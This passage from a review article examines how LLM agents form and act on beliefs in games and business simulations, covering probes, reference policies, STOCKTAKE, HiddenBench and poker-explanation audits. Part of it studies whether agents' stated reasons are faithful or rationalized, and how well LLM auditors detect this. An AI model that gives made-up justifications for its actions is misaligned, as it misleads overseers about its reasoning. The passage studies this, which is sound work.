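The comparison does show that the models could have earned higher payoffs by doing a short calculation, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how they chose their moves. Sobotka and colleagues found the same problem with beliefs that the models stated themselves. Best responses to its own stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

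### Whether the model did the inferring

A probe might itself compute the hidden variable from simpler facts in the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a common safeguard, the control task, in which the researcher assigns random labels and checks whether the probe can learn those too. If it can, its success with the real labels is less informative.

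Sobotka and colleagues used a control better suited to games, training another linear model on the raw game information, such as past moves and payoffs, without the language model's activations. For the equilibrium strategies and the opponent's type, this control did no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better. A linear model can't calculate either variable from the raw information, so the language model must have done at least part of the computation.

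For the opponent's strategy, the control was almost as accurate as the probe. This is expected, because estimating the strategy mostly means counting how often the opponent has played A. But the payoff comparison also uses this variable. Its results show that the models made poor use of information in their prompts, and the results would look much the same if no model had inferred the strategy.

Even the successful controls leave some doubt, because a large network produces thousands of nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and a probe may be able to assemble the answer from them even if the model never does. A nonlinear control trained on the same raw information, or a probe on a network with random weights, would help test this. Sobotka and colleagues offer some evidence against this possibility by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the opponent's type to someone who already has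 the activations. A probe that needed many examples to find the answer would save few bits. At the best layer, the activations cut the number of bits by nearly half for Llama and Qwen, but only by about a sixth for gpt-oss. The researchers ran the raw-information control only on Llama in the matrix games, not in poker or The Chameleon.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but those parts no longer influenced the answer.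 In the middle layers, the same parts did influence the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The experimenters split the activations into many features and ranked them twice, by how much they mattered to the probe and by how much they mattered to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the outputs, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%.

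Sobotka and colleagues used the probe's weights as the steering direction, but the best direction for reading a variable is not necessarily the best one for changing it. The weak steering effect in the games may therefore mean that the models make little use of their beliefs, or that the experimenters steered in the wrong direction.

The closest independent test on LLM agents is *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, in which Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid world. They trained probes to predict the agent's logged position and whether it had the key to a locked door. After the model reasoned about its move, its actions fit the decoded beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. The probe's accuracy in identifying the agent's exact cell fell from 34.8% to 13.1%.

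That improvement in fit is hard to interpret. To judge whether a move suited a belief, Okcu and colleagues had to estimate from the model's moves how much it valued each position. These estimates predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. The apparent gain in consistency may therefore partly reflect better estimates. The model could also see the whole grid, so the probes tested how well it represented the map rather than whether it could infer something hidden.

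In a separate experiment, Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations toward a particular action near the end of the model's reasoning. This produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a push in a random direction. Adding to the reasoning a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice switched the preferred action in at least 62.5% of cases even when the model was almost certain. Although the activations at that point had clearly shown how settled the model was on an action, editing them gave little control over which action it took. The researchers did not try to change the model's beliefs about the grid here.

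Other work has had more success with interventions on beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-weight models long sequences of letters produced by hidden Markov models, simple random processes whose hidden state changes by chance and affects which letter comes next. They trained linear probes to predict the exact posterior over hidden states instead of the hidden state itself. Across 40 such processes, the best probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the posterior, while probes trained on shuffled posteriors failed.

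When Balcells and colleagues replaced the activations that encoded one belief with those for another, the models' predictions shifted toward the letters the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not produce this shift. They derived the direction of the change by predicting activations from beliefs, the reverse of what a probe does. This may be one reason their interventions worked better.

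The task was also easier to connect to a belief, because the posterior gives a prediction of the next letter in a single linear step, whereas a player in a matrix game must combine a belief with payoffs before choosing. Balcells and colleagues selected processes that the models already predicted well, and they acknowledge that the effect might come entirely from the part of the belief that encodes the next letter's probabilities. Their results show that a decoded posterior can affect a model's output, but not that the beliefs decoded in games do.

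### What counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that an internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer, coherent across related beliefs, and uniform across subjects, and it should guide what the model does.

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief more narrowly, as the estimate of a hidden variable that a linear probe can read from the activations that feed into the choice of action. They make accuracy the main criterion because a game specifies the right answer, which is often missing elsewhere. Their definition deliberately doesn't require the model to use the information, because they want to measure how well it does so.

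If the definition of belief requires use, weak steering is a reason to doubt that the probe found a belief. Under the narrower definition, weak steering is evidence that the model has a belief but acts on it poorly. Sobotka and colleagues argue that the two readings largely coincide, since either way the model fails to use accurate information in a form that its later layers could read. But those layers may not have learned to read it, and the two readings suggest different remedies. A model that has drawn a conclusion but doesn't use it needs to learn to connect it to its choice, while a model that never drew the conclusion needs to learn to infer it.

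*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related distinction between a model knowing something and people learning it from information stored in the model. If a probe gives the King a 75% probability in the example hand while the agent says 50%, the researcher has learned something about the opponent's card, but this doesn't establish whether the agent knew it.

Sobotka and colleagues report one result that counts against the idea that models' activations hold knowledge their answers leave out. In the matrix games, at the moment of choice, the model's verbal answer was easier to decode from its activations than the truth was. If either estimate counts as the model's belief, this result favors the stated one. However, verbal answers might be easier to decode only because they follow cruder patterns, for example if the model tends to repeat a few round numbers.

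## Separating failure to infer from failure to act

An agent that does badly in a game with hidden information may have misjudged the hidden state, or judged it well and then made a poor choice. These failures need different remedies but can produce the same result.

Suppose the opponent in the poker example bets every card, so that calling with the Queen breaks even on average and folding loses one chip. If the agent folds, it loses the same chip whether it inferred badly or chose badly, but its belief about the opponent's card shows which mistake it made. Folding is the right choice if the King is 90% likely, so an agent that believed this made its mistake in the inference, while one that believed 60% made its mistake in the choice, because calling would still lose less on average than folding.

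### Privileged and fair references

To judge how much a mistake lost, an evaluator needs a reference policy, a computed way of playing to compare with the agent's. A privileged reference uses information the agent doesn't have. Here it would use the opponent's card to call against the Jack and fold against the King, winning half a chip per hand on average. A fair reference uses only the agent's own observations, so the best it can do is call and break even on average.

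The agent that folds is 1.5 chips behind the privileged reference and one chip behind the fair one. The half-chip difference comes from not seeing the card, which no player in that seat could avoid. Even a perfect player would seem to make mistakes when compared with the privileged reference.

A fair reference removes that half chip, but the remaining chip could still come from either a failure to infer or a failure to act. To tell which, the evaluator also needs evidence of what the agent believed, such as its stated probability for the King.

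*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a privileged reference. In the simulation, a language model runs a supermarket for up to 180 days. It sets prices, decides which products to put on the shelf, and orders stock from five competing suppliers per product. The model can see each supplier's prices but not its quality score, which affects product returns and customer ratings. It can also read news stories, but not the numbers that set their effect on demand and costs.

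The reference, a set of fixed rules that uses both the quality scores and the news effects, finished with a net worth of 131,510. The best of the seven language models, GPT-5.5, finished with 24,351, even though Zhang and colleagues report only each model's strongest run.

Missing information explains only part of this gap. The rules adjusted 38 products a day, while no model averaged more than eight in its reported run. A model doesn't need a supplier's quality score to change more prices. The total doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

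The same problem affects the results on suppliers. Across all runs, the models chose the best-quality supplier for 21.5% of order lines and the cheapest for 55.6%. They could look up return rates and customer ratings, which are clues to quality, and GPT-5.5 usually did. Yet no model chose the best supplier more than 35% of the time in any reported run. Without a reference limited to those clues, we can't tell whether the models ignored them or the clues were too weak to identify the best supplier. Zhang and colleagues say their reference is not directly comparable with the models and their analysis of failures is diagnostic, not causal.

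### A supply chain with six hidden processes

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a business simulation for which a fair reference can be computed. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Customers normally want about 20 units a week. Sea freight costs about $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. Every week, the agent reads a report, places an order and writes a rationale for it.

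Six hidden processes can cause trouble:

| Process | Possible trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | a promotion, a seasonal rise or a lasting decline | noisy sales figures and forecasts |
| Supplier | failing to deliver, or going out of business | a scorecard that is one level too favorable |
| Freight prices | a price spike | a noisy price index |
| Port | congestion or a customs hold | how many days ships wait for a berth |
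| Quality | a high rate of defects | a noisy inspection result |
| Canal | a closure | how many ships passed through, with a false alarm looking the same as a closure for the first week |

Each process moves between conditions at random, with probabilities that depend on its current condition and how long that condition has lasted. The processes are independent of one another and of the agent's actions. The random seed therefore fixes every delay, change in demand and noisy reading before the agent starts. Deb and Krishnan call this record the event tape. Any two policies that run on the same tape face the same events.

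### How the fair reference works

The reference estimates the state of each process with a Bayes filter. Each week, the filter works out how the process may have changed since the previous week and then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. Let *bₜ*(*x*) be the probability it gives to condition *x* in week *t*, let P(*x* | *x*′) be the chance of moving from condition *x*′ to *x*, and let Q(*yₜ* | *x*) be how likely the reading *yₜ* is in condition *x*. Then

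*bₜ*(*x*) ∝ Q(*yₜ* | *x*) Σ P(*x* | *x*′) *bₜ₋₁*(*x*′),

where the sum runs over all previous conditions *x*′, and ∝ means that the filter rescales the results so that they add up to one.

A simplified demand process has two conditions. Normal sales average 20 units a week, and sales during a four-week promotion average 26. Both have a standard deviation of 4. In any normal week, the chance that a promotion starts the next week is 3%.

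If the filter was certain last week that demand was normal, it predicts a 3% chance of a promotion this week. The report then shows sales of 29 units. Assuming a normal distribution, this figure is more likely under a promotion than under normal demand by a factor of

exp{[(29 − 20)² − (29 − 26)²] / (2 × 4²)} = exp(2.25) ≈ 9.5.

The odds of a promotion rise from 0.03/0.97 to about 0.29, a probability of 23%. One high sales figure doesn't make a promotion likely, because promotions are rare. The filter predicts a 25% probability for the following week, since a promotion that had started would still be running and a new one might begin. If sales that week are 27, which is 4.5 times as likely with a promotion as without one, the probability rises to 60%.

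Because the processes are independent, the reference can run six small filters instead of one large one. The six filters track 24 conditions in total, while a single filter would have to track 3,840 combinations, even before counting how long each condition had lasted.

To choose an action, the reference draws about 200 possible futures from its current probabilities. It estimates the cost of each option on a short list in each future, then picks the option with the lowest average cost. The options include ordering nothing, ordering enough for four or six weeks, and using air freight. The procedure isn't optimal, because the list is short and the cost estimates assume a simple ordering rule for later weeks.

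### The skill score

Deb and Krishnan also run a simple rule that ignores all the symptoms. Each week, it orders enough to bring the total in stock and in transit back to about 93 units. They then score the agent's total cost on a scale between the two policies:

skill = (*C*_rule − *C*_agent) / (*C*_rule − *C*_reference).

A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than the simple rule, and 1 means that it matched the fair reference, whose cost they average over 20 runs. On one tape, the rule cost $9,101, the reference cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539. The model's skill was therefore

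(9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 / 2,169 ≈ 0.26.

It saved about a quarter of what the reference saved by using the symptoms. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and 33 of the 196 scored runs beat the reference's average cost.

To find out what the models had noticed, Deb and Krishnan had a small language model, GPT-5 mini, read each week's rationale and list which of the six processes the rationale described as a current problem. The grader did not see the event tape. A remark that freight was still cheap did not count as naming freight, but blaming a late delivery on the port counted as naming the port.

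A manual check confirmed all ten sampled detections and nine of ten sampled misses. Another grader produced exactly the same list for only 43 of 100 sampled weeks, but the two graders agreed 89% of the time on which real problems the rationale had named.

### Similar diagnoses, different costs

Four models each played 50 tapes once. The skill scores leave out one tape on which the simple rule beat the reference. The last column shows how often a model ran out of stock in weeks when it had correctly named a problem. It covers only the 15 "persistent" tapes, in which several weeks of port congestion overlapped with a rise in demand.

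| Model | Problems detected | Average delay, weeks | Skill | Runs worse than the simple rule | Stockouts in diagnosed weeks, persistent tapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 8 of 49 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 9 of 49 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 28 of 49 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 22 of 49 | 40% |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week each began, but their costs differed widely. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they know. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical run was somewhat better than its averages suggest, since its median skill was 0.15 and it beat the simple rule on 28 of the 50 tapes.

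Across all tapes, every model ran out of stock more often in troubled weeks that it had diagnosed (24% to 34%) than in those it had missed (11% to 19%). This could mean that models recognized problems and failed to respond, but the rates are hard to interpret. Severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand, so some of these stockouts reflect how bad the week was. A stockout can also result from an order placed weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose.

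A low stockout rate doesn't necessarily mean good decisions either, because an agent can keep its shelves full by overpaying. On the persistent tapes, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest stockout rate and the highest skill, at 0.70, while Grok 4.5 had the lowest stockout rate and a skill of −0.24. Deb and Krishnan do not use the stockout rate to rank the models.

The rationales show mistakes in both directions. In the run that scored 0.26, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the port congestion in week 16. By week 22, it had been out of stock for two weeks but ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congested port. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port cleared.

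DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more when 117 were already in transit. It still had to pay for all this after the canal reopened, and the run scored −1.45.

### How much a correct diagnosis shows

A model can name a problem without having inferred the hidden state. The grader gives credit to a model that blames a delay on a 16-day wait at the port, even though the weekly report states that figure. The detection rate also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that listed all six problems every week would detect everything without delay. A model that raised many false alarms would probably also overspend on protection, as Deb and Krishnan suspect the two lowest-scoring models did.

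The evidence that false alarms were not the cause is stronger for Claude Sonnet 5. In each of the nine runs where it did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the entire cost gap between it and the rule. About nine in ten of its air orders in those runs coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly overreacting to real problems.

An agent also needs to judge how long a problem will last. In week 22, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly said that the port was congested, but expected its 104 units to arrive over weeks 23 to 25. The port didn't clear until week 25, and the delayed orders then arrived all at once. Deb and Krishnan describe this run as free of detection errors, but the model's wrong forecast was a failure of inference.

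The reference also has an advantage over the agents in forecasting. Its filters use the simulator's true probabilities, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, up to a fixed limit. The agents' prompt describes the processes only in words. An agent could reasonably expect the congestion to end sooner, and the resulting loss would look like a failure to act. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference and interpret a skill of 1 as the standard for a player who knows the true probabilities. The agents have a smaller advantage, because they can pay to learn the true state of the canal or the supplier, which the reference never does.

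Doing nothing about a known problem can also be the right choice. GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection in 63% of the tapes with serious quality problems, although it mentioned the problems in its rationales. Deb and Krishnan count this as underusing the available remedies. But an inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of the defective units. At the worst defect rate, 6%, a shipment of 20 units contains 1.2 defective ones on average, so an inspection would rescue 0.84. Each rescued unit saves at most $35 in rework and lost sales, so GPT-5.4 was right not to spend $40 inspecting a shipment of that size to save about $29.

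### Giving agents better estimates

Another approach is to give the agent better beliefs and see whether it plays better. The Werewolf study by Gao and colleagues added estimates of each player's likely role to agents' prompts. An external program, called a belief layer, computed these estimates from what a given agent had seen.

After each relevant event, the program adjusts the log odds that a player has a given role. The adjustment is the product of three factors: how strong that type of event is as evidence, whether it counts for or against the role, and how credible the speaker seems. The designers chose these factors by hand, so the result isn't a true posterior.

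The full experiment had 1,080 games in eight conditions, all played by the same DeepSeek model. Four of the conditions differed in who received the estimates.

| Who received the estimates | Games | Wins for the villagers' side | Actions matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | n/a |
| Villagers' side only | 150 | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 9.2% |
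| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 20.7% |

The difference between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. In 58 of the 200 matched pairs, the villagers' side won only with the estimates, and in 21 it won only without them.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless decline to attribute the improvement to the information in the estimates. If that information had helped players identify the werewolves, it should have helped the villagers' side most when only that side received it. But the villagers' side won more often when only the werewolves received it. The agents also rarely acted against the top suspect. Finally, the agents without estimates received a prompt designed around beliefs but with the beliefs removed, which may have made them play worse than with an ordinary prompt.

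Their caution is justified, but two of these reasons are weaker than they appear. The difference between 25.3% and 31.3% is about 1.2 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The overall match of 21% also combines players with opposite aims. A werewolf's top suspect will usually be a teammate, whom it has little reason to vote out. The match was much higher when only the villagers' side had the estimates.

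Even then, ignoring the top suspect wasn't clearly a mistake, because the top suspect in that condition was a werewolf 49.3% of the time, compared with about 37.5% for a random guess. When Gao and colleagues pressed agents harder to follow the estimates, the match rose only from 25% to 28%. The villagers' side won 36.2% of those games, compared with 41.2% with the milder prompt. With 80 games per prompt, that difference could easily be due to chance.

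One result suggests the information did matter. The witch, who is on the villagers' side, can poison another player. When everyone had the estimates, witches poisoned 4 players on their own side, down from 22 when nobody had them, while the number of werewolves they poisoned stayed at 7. If the longer prompt had only made witches more cautious, both numbers should have fallen. But the counts are small, and poisonings are too rare to explain the whole change in win rate.

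Gao and colleagues propose two further conditions to settle the question. One would shuffle the content of the estimates but keep their format, so any remaining benefit could not come from the information. The other would give agents a prompt written without beliefs in mind, as a better baseline.

### The full-information control

An evaluator can also give the agent the hidden facts. In the poker example, the evaluator tells the agent that the opponent has the Jack and asks it to choose again. If the agent now calls, it can use the right information once it has it. If it still folds, better inference would not have helped. *LUMINA* extends this idea to other skills by having an oracle perform one skill perfectly and measuring how much the agent improves.

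*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses a full-information control to study groups of agents. In each of the 65 tasks in its benchmark, HiddenBench, a group must choose among several options. Every agent receives the shared facts, which favor a wrong answer, and some facts that no other agent has. The agents aren't told that their information differs.

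In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels and supplies and that getting there means crossing a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know facts that together rule out East Town. The group needs all four facts to see that North Hill is the right choice.

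Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, while single agents that received all the facts did so in 80.7%. The models could therefore solve most of the tasks, and the groups failed because of how they handled divided information. But this comparison doesn't show whether the agents failed to share their facts or shared them but failed to combine them.

Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks by making every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 96.7%, above the 73.3% that single agents achieved on the same tasks with full information. The agents could combine the facts once they had all shared them.

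Instructing the agents to share everything raised accuracy only to 46.7%. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion after each round didn't help, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the low accuracy. A later version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports that groups did substantially better when each agent had to bring up new facts and challenge the group's leading answer.

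These agents drew sound conclusions from the facts they had and chose accordingly, but they failed to obtain the facts they were missing. The agents in Task2Quiz that never tried to open a box failed in the same way. Dividing failures into inferring and acting can hide this problem, because asking a question is an action meant to improve a belief.

The 50-point gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues selected the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65, and the researchers kept only those it solved at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. This makes the tasks suitable for studying how groups pool information, but the 80.7% is weak evidence of how well models make decisions in general.

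Full information also makes some decisions much easier. Once all the facts in a HiddenBench task are known, one option is clearly right. A poker player who knows that the opponent has the Jack no longer has to weigh any odds. An agent could therefore pass the control and still choose badly when it knows only that the King is 60% likely. To test whether an agent can act well on probabilities, an evaluator would have to supply the posterior instead of the card. In STOCKTAKE, this would mean adding the filters' probabilities to the weekly report and checking whether the models' costs fell.

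## Checking the reasons an agent gives for its moves

The agents in STOCKTAKE wrote a rationale for every order, and a second language model had to read the rationales to find out which problems the agents had noticed. A program can do more of this checking if the agent states its reasons in a fixed form and the engine computes quantities to compare them with.

### Turning an explanation into a record

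A program can't easily check a reason like "My hand is weak and the price is too high, so I folded." A structured record splits the reason into fields. An agent holding the Queen and facing a bet might enter "pot odds: 0.25", "chance of winning: 0.20" and "action: fold". The program can then compare each number with the engine's and test whether the action follows from the numbers entered. But the agent can only give reasons that fit the fields.

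Poker records often use two quantities, pot odds and equity. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that a player pays by calling. If the pot holds *P* chips and calling costs *c*, they equal *c* / (*P* + *c*), which in the example hand is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25. Equity is the player's chance of winning if nobody folds. With equity *E*, a call that ends the betting earns

*E* × *P* − (1 − *E*) × *c*

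more than a fold on average. This is positive when *E* is greater than the pot odds, which gives the threshold of one win in four mentioned earlier.

The chips are visible, so anyone can calculate the pot odds exactly. Equity depends on the opponent's hidden card, so calculating it requires an assumption about that card.

| What the calculation assumes about the opponent's card | Equity of the Queen | Better move at pot odds of 0.25 |
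|---|---|---|
| The card actually dealt (the Jack) | 1 | call |
| King or Jack, equally likely | 0.50 | call |
| Equilibrium betting | 0.25 | either |
| Bets every King and one Jack in ten | 0.09 | fold |

Poker software often makes the second assumption. It repeatedly deals the opponents random cards from the rest of the deck and counts how often the player wins. This ignores what the opponents' bets reveal, so an agent that reads a bet correctly can seem to have misjudged its hand.

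*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* describes a mistake found this way. GPT-4o called a King and a Ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, but an equity calculator gave the hand about a 60% chance of winning, which is roughly right against one random hand. The chance is lower against the hands a careful opponent raises with, so whether GPT-4o was wrong depends partly on how the opponent had bet.

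### Three accounts of each decision

Wang and colleagues built *TriEx* around such records. They had six LLMs and five rule-based players play Texas Hold'em in 50 matches of 30 hands. In this game, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear in three stages, called the flop, the turn and the river. Players can bet before the flop and after each stage.

Before choosing each action, the agent writes one or two sentences and fills in a form. It rates its hand as weak, medium or strong and its attitude to risk as conservative, neutral or aggressive. It picks a main goal from four options, such as limiting its losses or bluffing, and can name one opponent whose habits influenced it.

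The second account is the agent's profile of each opponent, made up of the five trait ratings described earlier. The agent sees this profile at every decision. By the end of a match, the models' rankings of the rule-based players correlated with the players' true styles at 0.73 to 0.83 for aggressiveness and 0.50 to 0.92 for risk tolerance.

The third account comes from an auditor, an LLM that took no part in the decision. It receives the explanation, the move, the opponent profiles and the engine's figures for hand strength and pot odds, then scores the explanation's faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its instructions include some fixed scoring rules. For example, if an agent calls itself conservative but raises by three-quarters of the pot or more, the auditor can't score the agent's description of its attitude to risk above 2. The auditor also reports whether the explanation looks like a rationalization,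 a reason made up to justify the move. The six models that played also served as auditors.

A program scores the same decisions by fixed rules. The table gives both sets of results for 2,427 decisions.

| Stage | Decisions | Auditors' average score | Program's average score | Rationalized, auditors | Rationalized, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 1,533 | 3.92 | 4.49 | 31% | 15% |
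| Flop | 411 | 3.03 | 4.13 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn | 291 | 2.88 | 4.14 | 64% | 33% |
| River | 192 | 2.86 | 4.23 | 65% | 39% |

The auditors rated most explanations given before any shared cards appeared as faithful, but flagged more than 60% of the later ones as rationalizations. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents explain themselves less faithfully as the game becomes more complex. The program's scores fell much less, and most of the later explanations still passed.

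Riskier play explains little of the change in the auditors' verdicts. The auditors flagged 77% of high-risk actions and 38% of other actions, but the share of high-risk actions rose only from 9% before the flop to 17% on the turn and river. That increase alone would raise the flagged share by about three percentage points, but the flagged share rose by more than thirty.

The auditors may account for part of the decline. Individual auditors agreed with the program most before the flop, and on the river their scores correlated with the program's at only 0.12 to 0.27. Auditors that find complex hands hard to judge could mistake a sound explanation for a rationalization, so the experiment can't separate worse explanations from worse auditing.

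### What the auditors and the program measure

Over all stages, each auditor's scores had a rank correlation of between 0.29 and 0.39 with the program's. A rank correlation is 1 if two scorers put the decisions in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The paper reports a correlation of 0.78 for the auditors' combined scores and attributes the higher figure to combining them. But the appendix links the lower figures to a stricter version of the rules, which adds pot odds and bet sizes, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from combining the scores.

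How much these correlations show about explanations depends on what the program scores. One passage in the paper describes a check that penalizes contradictions and missing claims in the explanation. Another describes a check of only the executed move's legality, size and fit with the odds. Under the second check, a sound move would get full marks even if the agent's explanation were nonsense.

The results suggest that the program's flags depend heavily on the move itself. The program flagged all 278 high-risk actions as rationalized, and these make up more than half of its flags. The agents are unlikely to have explained every one of these large bets badly.

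If the program mainly scores moves, its agreement with the auditors is weak evidence that they can recognize a faithful explanation. An auditor that ignored the explanation and gave every bad move a low score would also agree with the program. To test for this, an experimenter could swap explanations between decisions that led to the same move. An auditor that takes the explanation into account should change its scores.

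Wang and colleagues advise using the auditors to compare explanations and not to give them absolute scores.

The auditors did better when judging opponent profiles. They correctly identified whether an agent had ranked an opponent too high or too low in 95% to nearly 100% of cases. Their scores for the profiles' accuracy were much less reliable, with correlations from 0.12 for Qwen3-32B to 0.72 for GPT-4.1-mini.

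This task was much easier, however, because the prompt listed the agent's ratings next to the statistics from the log and explained how to rank them. An auditor only had to compare positions in two short lists. The high accuracy doesn't show that an auditor would spot a mistaken profile without those statistics.

### Copying the reference numbers

The agents in TriEx also received some of the numbers that the auditors and the program later used to check them. Their prompt included the pot odds to two decimal places. According to the appendix, they also received the engine's equity estimate, although the prompt printed there doesn't include it.

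Wang and colleagues supplied the equity estimate to make the agents' play less random and easier to compare. An agent that reads an equity of 0.80 and enters "strong" has only put that number into words. The check can catch an agent that ignores or contradicts what it was given, but it can't show that the agent could have judged the hand by itself.

The check also depends on the equity estimate's assumption about random cards. If an agent rated its own hand lower after a cautious opponent suddenly made a large bet, its claim would conflict with the engine's figure because the agent had used more of the evidence.

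### Editing the opponent profiles

A reference number can show whether a claim fits the game. An experimenter can test whether a piece of information influenced a move by changing that information and checking whether the move changes. Wang and colleagues did this with the opponent profiles. They replayed logged decisions with one trait rating sharply raised or lowered, so that a rating of 0.50 became 0.92 or 0.08, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

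The agents then chose a different action from the logged one in about 26% of cases. Wang and colleagues also report that 88% to 89% of the results were in the expected direction, and conclude that agents' beliefs about their opponents causally affect their play.

But agents often change their moves when nothing in the prompt has changed. For aggressiveness, Wang and colleagues ran each model 50 times with the edited profiles and 50 times with the original ones. On average, the six models chose a different action from the logged one in 25.3% of cases with the edit and 24.6% without it. The edit affected Llama 4 Maverick most, by about three percentage points.

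Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are similar, and base their argument on the direction of the changes. That evidence is also weak, because they don't explain how they counted decisions in which the action stayed the same. If those count as consistent, and half of the other 26% moved in the expected direction by chance, the total would be 87%, almost the same as the reported figure.

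The actions don't show a clear direction either. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded 5.0 percentage points less often than in the logged games when the experimenters increased its ratings of opponents' aggressiveness, and 4.8 points less often when they decreased them. Qwen3-32B raised about four points more often in both cases. Opposite edits should not have the same effect, so these shifts probably reflect a difference between the logged games and the reruns.

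The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the profiles influenced play. Even a clear effect would not have shown whether the explanations described it. An experimenter could test this with the form's field in which the agent names the opponent that influenced it. If the field is faithful, editing the named opponent's profile should change the move more often than editing the profiles of others.

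### From reasoning to conclusion to action

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) splits an explanation into parts that a program can compare. An agent reasons about its hand, states a conclusion such as "call", and sends an action to the engine. The conclusion may not follow from the reasoning, or the action may not match the conclusion.

The study covers Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, again in Texas Hold'em. In the main runs of 200 hands per model, four copies of the same model played at one table with different instructions. One set of instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning and a line stating the decision. In separate runs with Haiku and DeepSeek, every player had to fill in a short form before acting, giving its equity, pot odds, a decision rule and its decision. Unlike the agents in TriEx, these players had to estimate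 their equity themselves.

Yufeng Wang first used a program to check whether the agents' actions matched their conclusions. It searched their prose for phrases such as "best to call" and found a mismatch in 26.4% of Haiku's readable replies and 22.0% of Flash-Lite's. Almost all the mismatches disappeared when the program read the decision line instead. The phrase search had often picked the wrong action when an agent mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger".

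The table sets these mismatches against misapplied rules, which are decisions that contradict the rule and numbers in the agent's own form.

| Model | Action contradicts conclusion, read from prose | Action contradicts conclusion, read from decision line | Conclusion contradicts the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% | not tested |
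| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few readable | 1.4% | 3.1% |

Yufeng Wang concludes that agents do what they say they will do, and that problems arise earlier, when the agents draw a conclusion from their reasoning. For Haiku, misapplied rules were 16 times as common as mismatches between conclusion and action. For DeepSeek, they were only about twice as common, and 38% of its replies were left out of the count because they lacked a complete form.

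Yufeng Wang presents this as a more exact account of the gap between knowing and doing in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* The scores in that study also fit this account. Its judge rated 20 explanations from each of five models on a scale from 0 to 2. In both poker games, every model scored higher for matching its action to its reasoning than for getting the facts right. The smallest, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 1.53 for consistency and 0.18 for facts in Leduc poker.

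The low mismatch rates may be weak evidence that agents act for the reasons they give. To pass, an agent only has to write the same action, such as "call", twice in one reply, first on the decision line and then in the format that the engine reads. An agent that chose its action for reasons unrelated to its explanation would pass just as easily.

### Whose rule did the agent break?

The form asks Haiku to write the rule that it should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Haiku completed the form in 1,928 decisions, 62.1% of which matched the action the rule gives with simulated equity. Yufeng Wang sorted 653 of the errors into three groups. In 37.8%, Haiku's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15. In 33.4%, its numbers were reasonable but its decision did not follow from them and the rule. The remaining 28.8% were close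 decisions.

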